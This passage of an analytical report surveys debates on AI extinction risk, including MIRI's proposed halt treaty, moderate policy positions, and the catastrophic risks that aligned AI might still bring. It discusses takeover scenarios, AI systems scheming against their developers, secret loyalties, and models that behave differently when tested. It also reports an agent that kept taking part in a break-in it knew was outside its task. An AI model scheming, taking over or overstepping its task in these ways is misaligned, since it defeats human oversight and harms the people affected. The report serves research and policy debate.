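ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

After that, anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. A later analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the rate for catching up with capabilities someone has already reached might be as high as 60 times a year, which would shorten the period to a little over a year. The agreement therefore also bans research into making general-purpose AI more capable or much more efficient to train, training it outside monitored facilities, and designing better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.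 To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Members would first respond to violators, including countries outside the agreement, with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. It is unclear whether governments would accept such terms or could make them work, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. They suggest lifting the restrictions when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree on methods that work, and when there are strong controls on misuse.

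They also respond to the hope that AI could do the alignment research, so that a short pause would be enough. They concede that this might work if companies had a proper plan and were far more careful than they are now. But they doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly, or that people could make them aligned or controllable enough to do useful work. They call the approach "an irresponsible gamble". That is mainly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and it does not show that the approach would fail.

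Parts of the draft treaty are already out of date. It mainly regulates training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of this research, governments will also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. AI already does most of the coding on Leike's team. A treaty written now would probably need stricter terms, which supports the claim that delay makes a halt harder.

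### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

Collier argues that MIRI's pessimism depends on AI improving suddenly, since gradual progress would give people more than one attempt at alignment. Harms responds by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers detected late. Engineers may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they would still get only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

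Harms is right that people may be unable to recover from a mistake with the first system that could take over. But how likely they are to make that mistake depends on what they have learned from weaker systems, and they will learn more if those systems resemble the first dangerous one. Collier makes much the same point in the comments on Harms's essay. She claims only that gradual progress might save humanity, and says the book has to rule this out to support its claim that everyone will die. She also doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. Biologists she consulted were very sceptical that an AI could design the necessary weapons without many slow experiments.

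In the same comments, Collier credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with a related point, that companies will probably build superintelligence in a world quite different from today's. By then, they may have spent years using powerful AI and dealing with its failures. The book's more careful claim, that everyone would die if a company built superintelligence now with present methods, may be true. But to get from that claim to the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that those years will make no important difference, and Shlegeris thinks they hardly try. He expects the period to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, so he prefers more incremental measures. A reader commenting on *The problem* at LessWrong, an online forum, similarly asked whether three years of working with nearly human-level systems would change MIRI's conclusion.

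Kraus finds this gap in the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful AI regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague begins. By late 2026, however, the EU was enforcing rules on advanced models and companies were routinely testing theirs for deception, so Kraus was right that the world would not stay the same.

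Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies could make their models harder to steal, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable system writes. MIRI replies that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to power at once and would need only one to work. Harms adds that it could earn money, make friends and get access to laboratories, or persuade people to hand over control. These replies make a takeover plausible, but they do not show that defences are useless. Better defences might at least stop or expose weaker misaligned systems, giving people more chances to learn before they face a stronger one.

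### Whether a halt needs near-certain doom

Most of these objections are to the claim that disaster is nearly certain. Collier says she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, and Kraus grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. In a May 2026 post, MIRI (2026) put its claim more mildly than the actual book does, saying that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

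Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case for the draft agreement does not depend on near-certainty either. They note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Harms tries the argument on someone much more optimistic. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He gives a 90 percent chance that people eventually build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30 percent chance that better methods then fail too. He adds a 40 percent chance that nobody shuts the systems down after frightening near misses, and an 80 percent chance that they are able to kill or disempower everyone.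 Multiplied together, these give

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Bentham's Bulldog finds even this risk insane, and says the average reader is more likely to die this way than in a car crash. But he thinks the book is wrong to leave people thinking they should pursue a ban because everything else is futile.

Harms thinks the calculation understates how closely the steps are related. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than expected, and better methods are also less likely to succeed. If the chance that those methods fail is 60 percent instead of 30, and the chance that nobody shuts the systems down is 70 percent instead of 40, the total rises to about 9 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on treating the steps as independent.

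He also objects that the estimate is low partly because it assumes that people may stop development. The 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a global ban, and so does the chance of a shutdown after near misses. The low estimate is therefore a poor reason to oppose a ban, since it already includes the chance of one. Without those two steps, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7 percent, as the risk if people build superintelligence and nobody shuts it down.

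The case for a halt can hold at much lower odds of extinction, but its supporters then have more to prove. If extinction is 95 percent likely and no milder measure would help, almost any halt is better than continuing. At 10 percent, supporters also have to show that a halt would reduce the risk clearly more than better testing, control measures or a slower pace, and that it would not create comparable dangers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a secret project might escape detection and that governments could abuse some of their new powers, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could always end it sooner.

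What MIRI calls an "off switch" is the part of its programme that depends least on catastrophe being likely. MIRI wants governments to find out who is building advanced AI and where the chips are, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree on who can order a shutdown and how. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could support all of this without wanting a shutdown yet. But MIRI thinks an off switch is useful only if governments use it before anyone builds superintelligence, and it does not think they can reliably tell when that point is near.

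## Moderate positions and what they ask for beyond the status quo

Many people think AI takeover is a serious danger but far from certain, and want a range of measures short of an immediate worldwide halt. Their critics suspect that these measures amount to carrying on as before with more safety research. William MacAskill and Rob Bensinger argued about this in 2025, after MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and much of their disagreement was about what MacAskill had not said.

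### What the review seemed to recommend

In his review of the book, posted on X, MacAskill called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important" but mainly criticised the book's arguments. The book says it must become illegal everywhere for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. MacAskill thought this was extremely unlikely to happen and could backfire, because stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up, so more of them might be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thought the proposal distracted people from technical and governance work they could already be doing. If governments did want a ban, he suggested, they could ban particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks.

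Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He thought MacAskill believed that alignment was fairly easy, that progress would stay gradual, that even the least careful companies would behave responsibly, and that governments should not monitor computing power. He read MacAskill's rejection of the ban as ruling out almost any limit on the race. MacAskill's chain of AI generations, in which each one helps to align the next, sounded to him like advice to move through the generations as fast as possible.

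Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger he had thought this "a ridiculous straw man". As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of takeover at perhaps 5 percent, considered that far too high, and thought the companies were reckless and incompetent about it. MacAskill was more hopeful than MIRI because he thought things might go well even if companies were careless. Shlegeris said that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often mistake this for a plan to guarantee it.

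He was right that a forecast is not a recommendation. Someone who gives a town a 5 percent chance of flooding is not advising it for or against building a levee. But a reader who hears only the forecast has to guess which the forecaster would recommend.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one paragraph. He agreed that, taken literally, the paragraph opposed making it illegal for companies to carry on as they were, which he thought implied "a kind of crazy worldview". But he guessed that MacAskill had meant to reject only an immediate global ban using crude tools, such as forbidding anyone to have more than eight graphics chips. MacAskill probably favoured monitoring computing power, regulation that would allow a slowdown, and even pauses that take effect only if stated conditions hold. Another participant pointed out that this description of a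 ban also misread the book. The book suggests eight advanced chips as a possible threshold for monitoring, and people could own more if they were not using them to bring superintelligence closer.

MacAskill later replied and largely confirmed what Shlegeris and Habryka had guessed. He admitted that his sentence about governing computing power was poorly worded. He "definitely" disagreed that government monitoring was a bad idea, because he likes society to have more options. He was also "very happy to say" that the option to slow down AI development would be extremely valuable, and that the current situation is "f-ing crazy".

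### What Bensinger conceded, and what he did not

By then Bensinger had added a note to his post linking to Habryka's correction and apologised in case he had got MacAskill wrong. He told Shlegeris that he had been overconfident. He thought he should have set out the tensions in the review and asked MacAskill how he would resolve them, instead of publishing a best guess.

But he still thought the review would mislead most of its readers. He said people might call a 1 in 10,000 risk "enormously important" if the whole world was at stake. He did not expect readers to infer that the companies were reckless, that governments should monitor advanced chips, or that the world might one day need to stop. He would have felt "dramatically more positive" about the review if MacAskill had added one sentence about the value of being able to slow down.

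Shlegeris disagreed that the review had misinformed anyone. He had asked AI systems to compare it with Bensinger's summary, and their answers described the summary as inaccurate and unfair. Neither man cited evidence about human readers. Bensinger's mistake is some evidence that the review could mislead people, since he works on these questions and still got MacAskill's position wrong. But he was not a typical reader, because he said he partly associated MacAskill with an earlier period, when he thought MacAskill was mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. MacAskill replied that even his first book had listed preventing them as a top cause. A reader unfamiliar with MacAskill would not have had that preconception, but would also have known less about what he wanted.

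Moderates can avoid this misunderstanding quite easily by showing alarm at the risk they do accept. Harms praised Bentham's Bulldog's review of the same book for a mood he finds "typically missing" among people sceptical of the danger. Bentham's Bulldog also rejected the book's conclusion, and his estimate of 2.6 percent is near the bottom of the range MacAskill gives, but he called even that risk insane. Harms disputed the estimate but still encouraged people to read the review. Bensinger's comparison with a plane that might crash was partly a complaint about this missing alarm, and MacAskill said he had some sympathy with it.

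MacAskill had a similar complaint about MIRI. The year before, he had tried to persuade a potential donor who took AI takeover very seriously, and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start funding it. He failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered this a dumb idea that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear it. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was largely responsible. He also worried that calls for a decades-long ban would make people despair, as he thinks some warnings about climate change have. He was undecided about whether the book's message did more good than harm overall.

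These are anecdotes, but in both, someone misunderstood what a speaker wanted. The donor thought a request for safety funding was a call for a halt, and Bensinger thought a speaker who rejected a halt wanted nothing done. Moderates are harder to misunderstand in either of these ways if they say plainly which restrictions to impose and when.

Shlegeris and Bensinger never agreed about who should have said more. Shlegeris pointed out that the book emphasised near-certain doom, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that. Bensinger answered that if both sides want chip monitoring and the ability to slow down, that agreement matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is between 20 and 50 percent or much higher. He listed other apparent points of agreement, including that governments should get much more involved. The disagreement about policy was therefore smaller than either the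 book or the review suggested.

### Whether many small measures add up

MacAskill calls his programme an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He thinks many technical and governance measures would each help a bit, that many of them are easy wins, and that people should be pushing on most of them now. They include ways to slow an intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration he expects once AI systems do most AI research. Ideally, the measures should not worsen other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

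One commenter asked how such measures could together delay advanced AI by several decades or make it safe, and why they did not include a plan that would work. Another did not think the easy wins would bring the risk below 50 percent.

Small measures can add up to a lot if they work independently. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the chance of takeover is 20 percent and that each of ten measures removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The risk then falls to

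0.2 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percent. But suppose that 5 of the original 20 percentage points come from cases in which alignment is so hard that only a long delay would help. The ten measures reduce the other 15 points to about 5 and leave these 5 untouched, so the total is about 10 percent. Another measure like the first ten would take off only about half a percentage point more, while a long enough delay might remove up to five.

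MIRI thinks that most of the risk comes from cases like these, so it regards a list of easy wins as a distraction. MacAskill thinks these cases account for much less of the risk. Whichever is right, his list should include something that would still help if alignment proves very hard. Slowing the intelligence explosion might help in that case, but better transparency alone would not.

Some improvements would not require slower development at all. In an online debate about the book, an alignment researcher imagined a company that never slows down and always spends 5 percent of its resources on reducing the risk of takeover. The researcher then estimated how likely it was that the company could safely hand over its safety research to AI systems capable of doing all of it. If the company spent its safety budget as AI companies could be expected to, there was a 25 percent chance that these systems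 would be scheming against it. If they were not scheming, there was still a 60 percent chance that the handover would go wrong in some other way, for example because the systems did poor work on questions whose answers are hard to check. The chance of failure is therefore

1 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.7.

If the company spent the same budget well, the two figures fell to 15 and 20 percent. Combining them the same way gives a failure rate of about 32 percent, though the researcher's rough total was 25 percent.

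The researcher admitted these were poor guesses and soon decided that 60 percent was too pessimistic. With 40 percent instead, the failure rate under ordinary spending would be 55 percent. Even so, choosing better research would remove a large part of the risk without changing the company's pace. But the failure rate would still be between a quarter and a third, and few moderates would consider that improvement enough.

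### Going faster now to go slower later

MacAskill wants society to be able to slow AI development, but he does not call for an immediate slowdown. In his reply to Bensinger, he said he kept changing his mind about whether faster or slower progress would be better at present, though he leaned towards thinking a speed-up would be mildly good.

MacAskill's reasoning depends on the supply of chips. Once AI can do AI research, it might improve very quickly through better software alone, on existing chips. If this happens while there are fewer chips, the improvement should be slower and not go as far, because building more computing power takes longer than improving software and is easier to control. An earlier start would also get society's attention sooner, leaving more time to invest in aligning stronger systems. He even thinks it would have been good if algorithms as efficient as human intelligence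 had been available to researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field.

A commenter replied that the Dartmouth researchers would then have started an intelligence explosion before anyone had considered the alignment problem. It would have begun very slowly, but AI would have sped up technology in general, including chip production. After a couple of decades, people might have lost too much control to get it back.

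MacAskill's argument could be right, but he does not ask the companies to slow down today, which leaves his position close to theirs on the issue MIRI cares about most. He differs from the status quo mainly in what he would want later, so it is important that somebody can carry that out when the time comes.

MacAskill's own forecast suggests that governments would have to prepare well in advance. He expects automated research to bring three to five years of AI progress in one year. MIRI's draft treaty would give countries 120 days to move their large chip clusters, and at that pace AI would advance as much in 120 days as it now does in 12 to 20 months. Governments would also have to negotiate the treaty before that period began.

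Bensinger argued similarly, without the arithmetic, that anyone who wants the option to slow down later should push hard for it now, even if they think they will probably never use it. He also wanted people who would support government action under certain conditions to announce those conditions loudly, in the form "If X is true, then governments should do Y", which would let others check whether X was true.

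People who hope AI will solve alignment can always say that the breakthrough will come next year, so he also asked them what result would convince them that it was not coming, how early they would expect to see that result, and how much time it would give governments to respond. MacAskill replied that the ability to slow down would be valuable, but he did not name such a result or say what should make people use that ability.

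### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Other moderates disagree with MIRI about what will most determine how fast society changes, which is a separate question from the odds of takeover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

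In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" with three parts: AI will automate most AI research within a few years and dramatically speed up progress, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans, and those systems will radically transform the world very shortly afterwards. He notes that each part combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Kapoor and colleagues mostly accept the claims about direction. They take automated AI research seriously enough to test for it, although their model of progress differs from that of most people who forecast an intelligence explosion. They mainly object to the idea that superintelligence would overcome everything that normally slows the effects of a new technology.

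Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Others reply that clinical trials will still take years even if AI discovers drugs much faster, and they often end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, for instance with computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. They think too few people take both AI and these obstacles seriously. They say many AI chief executives ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

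Kapoor and colleagues reject a somewhat different status quo than MIRI does. They oppose preserving existing institutions for their own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. MIRI mainly opposes the race between AI companies, which could continue unchanged even if every hospital and regulator in the country were reformed. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and plan for that.

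They describe alignment as only one of many defences, and think society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm, should become central because it is the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained some of their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean that AI's effects would be small. They used "alignment" more broadly than this report does, to include training models to refuse harmful requests. They thought this defence against misuse would always be brittle, because a model needs to know a lot about its users to judge what they intend, and giving it that information creates new security risks.

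They therefore wanted to put the main defences where attackers would try to do harm. Against mass AI-written phishing, for example, that would mean better email filters and account security. Many such defences would also help against misaligned AI. For instance, a laboratory that checks its orders carefully is harder for either a terrorist or an AI to fool.

Resilience and restraint can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a defence against superintelligence would require central control of AI. They were more worried about people using AI for their own ends, and thought resilience against that often meant making powerful AI more widely available. If more people have powerful models, more people can defend themselves, but governments will find it harder to enforce a halt. MacAskill wants governments to be able to monitor computing power, but he also worries about people using AI to concentrate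 power. So even someone who favours a "kitchen sink" approach has to choose between some measures. A public register of large chip clusters would probably concentrate little power compared with putting all advanced AI under one authority.

Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. MacAskill's position lacks such a warning, and their work may provide one. Most tests for recursive self-improvement use tasks on which success is easy to verify, and AI has progressed rapidly on them. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between these tasks and open-ended ones is growing, so their project CRUX tests AI agents on long, messy tasks, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly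 with better models.

If they are right that institutions change slowly, society may have many years to adapt and will have less need for an emergency brake. But the gradual takeover that Alexander describes could still happen. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice misalignment, but this would help only if they could recognise it and were still willing and able to act.

### Applying the test

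The table asks of each position what it would add to present practice and what would make it stop development.

| Position | What it adds to present practice | What would make it stop development |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | More alignment research, and a better choice of projects | Nothing beyond existing company rules and laws |
| Kitchen sink | Government monitoring of computing power, ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and many smaller technical and governance measures | Possibly an intelligence explosion, but MacAskill's reply sets no threshold |
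| Institutional reform | Stronger defences across society, reformed institutions, and open-ended tests of whether AI can do AI research | No condition among the four theses of Kapoor and colleagues, though their tests could give a warning |
| Halt | An enforced international agreement, with large chip clusters in monitored facilities | It would stop at once, and resume when researchers agree on proven alignment methods and there are strong controls on misuse |

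Nobody in the exchange over MacAskill's review defended doing only alignment research. That position is almost the same as the status quo, and its supporters are relying on alignment being fairly easy, since they have asked for nothing that would help if it is hard.

The kitchen-sink approach goes well beyond the status quo if its supporters push for all of it. If governments could see how companies were using large clusters of chips and order them to slow down, they would have a power over AI development that no company's safety framework provides. The narrower ban that MacAskill mentioned in his review, on training AI to work alone on long tasks, would go further still, because it would restrict one of AI companies' main products. He mentioned the ban as an option for governments but did not call for it.

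The approach ends up as the status quo if people adopt the easy measures and keep putting off the rest. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because measures that place little burden on companies are the most likely to become law or ordinary practice, as published safety frameworks did in California. Companies have more reason to resist the power to slow development, so it remains a plan for later.

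Kapoor and colleagues want changes far outside the AI industry, so their institutional reforms clearly add to present practice. But the reforms would do little to change the pace of AI development. They could reasonably answer that they are trying to make society safer at whatever pace AI develops, and that a stopping rule is a poor measure of that. This is a good answer for misuse and for accidents that society can recover from. It is a weaker answer for a takeover, because if the defences failed, nobody would get a chance to improve them.

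A moderate could combine the two programmes. Governments could agree in advance to limit how much computing power companies may use for automated AI research once expert reviewers rate AI agents' papers on AI research as highly as those of good human teams. The limit would stay in place until independent evaluators accept that the companies' safety work has kept up. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor MacAskill have proposed this, but it has the form Bensinger asked for. It specifies a result that outsiders can check and an action that governments would take, and it does not require anyone to believe that disaster is nearly certain.

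Choosing a trigger that goes off in time would be difficult. AI could greatly speed up AI research by doing only the parts that are easy to verify, such as writing code and running experiments, while people still supplied most of the ideas. Papers written by AI might then keep failing review well after the acceleration had begun. Governments would therefore also need to monitor the pace of progress inside companies, and to set up that monitoring before they knew whether they would need it.

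## The case that aligned AI could still bring catastrophe

Supporters of continued alignment work and supporters of a halt mostly disagree about whether researchers can align AI in time. Some critics of both think that much of the danger would remain even if researchers succeed. An aligned system is only as safe as the intentions of the people it obeys, since it would be working properly if it designed a plague on a government's orders.

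*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the causes of AI risk into misalignment, misuse and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise as AI becomes part of economies and governments, even if nobody intends them. The categories overlap in practice, but narrow alignment would directly remove only misalignment.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10 percent for five of the risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and inequality and unemployment. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. These figures are not estimates of extinction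 risk, since a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's future.

### Misuse and seizures of power

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a harmful project can consist of requests that look harmless. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because they don't know its software. An aligned model explains how the software works, interprets some logs and adapts some existing code for them. Each answer is permissible, but together they may make the break-in possible.

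Misuse could kill a great many people without ending humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why nobody would intervene, survive or adapt. Biological weapons are one of the more plausible ways that misuse could cause mass deaths. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, cite two 2024 studies in which people with a language model planned biological attacks no better than people with only the internet, but also 2025 evidence from AI companies that newer models do help. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment, but AI that could do all the work of a skilled team would remove much of that obstacle.

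The people who misuse AI could be the ones in charge of it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Today even dictators rely on people such as soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse an order, but AI could do their jobs. In the paper's view, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. They could build an AI workforce loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup and develop weapons.

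An AI workforce loyal to one ruler is perfectly aligned with that ruler. But a system with a secret loyalty is misaligned for everyone else who uses it, so some alignment research should help detect it. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, which is much like testing them for hidden goals. They also want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse and to share their best systems with several parties. They recommend that governments buy critical AI from more than one independent supplier.

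A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

### War between states

Two governments could each have perfectly obedient AI and still go to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* treats war as perhaps the most worrying form of misuse. New technologies have often been destructive in wars, and AI-assisted bioweapons and autonomous cyberweapons look feasible fairly soon. They may also be cheaper than nuclear weapons and harder to regulate. AI could speed up fighting so much that leaders have little time to decide, making unintended escalation more likely.

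AI might also make military decisions more precise and better considered, so the overview does not assume that automated command is always more dangerous. Better alignment could lead armies to use such systems more, because they have more reason to hand decisions to AI that reliably follows orders. Past wars are evidence that new weapons can make fighting deadlier, but none has permanently crippled civilisation. The case for an existential catastrophe therefore depends on weapons much more destructive than those of the past, or on a war that leaves survivors unable to recover.

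### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control without an attack or a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose its influence over civilisation even if each AI system does what its owner asks. They use "alignment" broadly, so that an economy or a state also counts as aligned if it gives people roughly what they want.

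Economies and states serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that both depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP and labour receives about 60 percent. People can buy coffee because many others grow, ship and serve it, and they can pay for it because they work too. If AI did most of this work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

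States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so rulers have a reason to educate them and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore its citizens.

Few people would choose this outcome, but a company that insisted on human decisions might lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind its competitors. The obvious remedies can also create new problems. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they rely for their income on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

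In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the extreme version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Letting AI make decisions would not by itself make either outcome permanent, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may still be able to replace the systems or take back the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show why people could not do this. They argue that strikes and protests would lose their force when neither employers nor rulers need human cooperation, and that AI surveillance could help a state stop unrest before it grows. This is plausible, but it requires AI to replace people in the security forces as well as the economy.

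*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's scenario for 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance and job losses have damaged trust when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Aligned systems could do much of this damage on human orders.

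Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can spread. The pandemic is good evidence of fast disruption, but most economies and supply chains recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that both accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. This is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, which leads governments to tighten it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public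 opinion. They consider opposition, but they don't show that it would fail. Jedlička doesn't think opposition would guarantee safety either, since he expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

People also have to notice a problem before they can oppose it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI's effects on society as diffuse and difficult to study or forecast. It adds that AI companies now use AI so heavily in their own work that they have more difficulty telling whether their safety oversight works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that the most consequential failure may be damage to how people and institutions detect and correct errors. Waiting for clear signs of danger would then be risky, because AI could be weakening the institutions that are supposed to recognise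 them.

### Großmann's three claims

Großmann also doubts that researchers could ever finish solving alignment. He first claims that it has no well-defined target. Human values differ, conflict and change over time, and AI may help change them. Intentions can be vague too, since they might mean a person's explicit instruction, their broader goal, or a result they would have approved of. Almost any bad outcome can therefore look "unintended" afterwards.

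Großmann imagines an AI in 2000 that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People at the time might reasonably have considered the AI aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by results would have to call the same AI misaligned. He concludes that developers need to define the target in advance. This is a stronger objection to aligning AI with human values in general than to narrow alignment, because a developer can require an agent to use only approved actions, and Großmann accepts that such precise targets exist.

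He then argues that even with a fixed target, nobody can give a general guarantee that a complex AI system will meet it in every situation. He relies partly on results from computer science. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. For systems that can run any possible program, it is undecidable whether they have a given non-trivial alignment property, which means no procedure can answer correctly for all of them, however long it runs.

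These worst-case results rule out a general method for verifying every system, but they do not show that any particular system is misaligned or impossible to verify. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can prove that many particular programs will. AI researchers might similarly design a system that is easier to check, or limit its actions so that they need to check less. Großmann acknowledges that restricted cases may be manageable. The results also give no estimate of how often real systems will fail.

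They do give a reason to distrust anyone who says that tests have proved a model safe in all conditions. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests that are typical of how people will use it. The highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 failures in every 10,000 uses. Over a billion uses, that would still allow about 300,000 failures. If the model can tell when researchers are testing it, even this limit may be wrong. Großmann similarly warns that near-perfect alignment may be too little when people use a system millions of times. But most failures would probably be harmless or reversible, so developers also need to know whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

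Finally, Großmann claims that aligned systems can be harmful when they work together. He cites a 2026 experiment with models trained to follow the constitution of Anthropic's Claude, in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than individual agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He also cites an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued, giving "peers doing it" as a reason.

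That agent was already misaligned, and Großmann concedes that none of the group experiments he cites began with agents shown to be perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore show that present safety training may not carry over to groups. Cases such as war better support the claim about perfectly aligned systems, because each side's AI can obey its own government and the result can still be terrible for both.

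He thinks MIRI makes the same mistake as many of the people it criticises. By calling for a halt until researchers have solved alignment, it treats alignment as a problem they can solve once and for all before development safely resumes. MIRI's draft treaty partly avoids this objection, because it also requires strong controls on misuse before the restrictions end. But if AI and institutions keep changing each other, no technical result could show that unrestricted AI development will be permanently safe.

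Großmann still calls alignment research an important form of risk control. But he wants society to monitor the effects of AI continually and make institutions more resilient now, because waiting for a complete solution to alignment could delay both.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment could make an AI takeover less likely but misuse more likely, because a would-be dictator has little use for an AI that ignores orders. They focus mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that is much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work.

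The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that fully aligned AGI is open to misuse by definition, since it tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system serves. A system that serves a small group puts everyone else at risk, but one that serves everyone whose interests matter morally leaves no one outside the group to harm. A system might also be aligned well enough not to take over but not well enough to carry out a tyrant's long, complicated plan. Reducing the risk of misalignment therefore does not, in principle, have to increase the risk of misuse.

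In practice, they think several popular techniques probably do increase the risk of misuse, although they call their assessment speculative.

| Approach | How it works | Assessment by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
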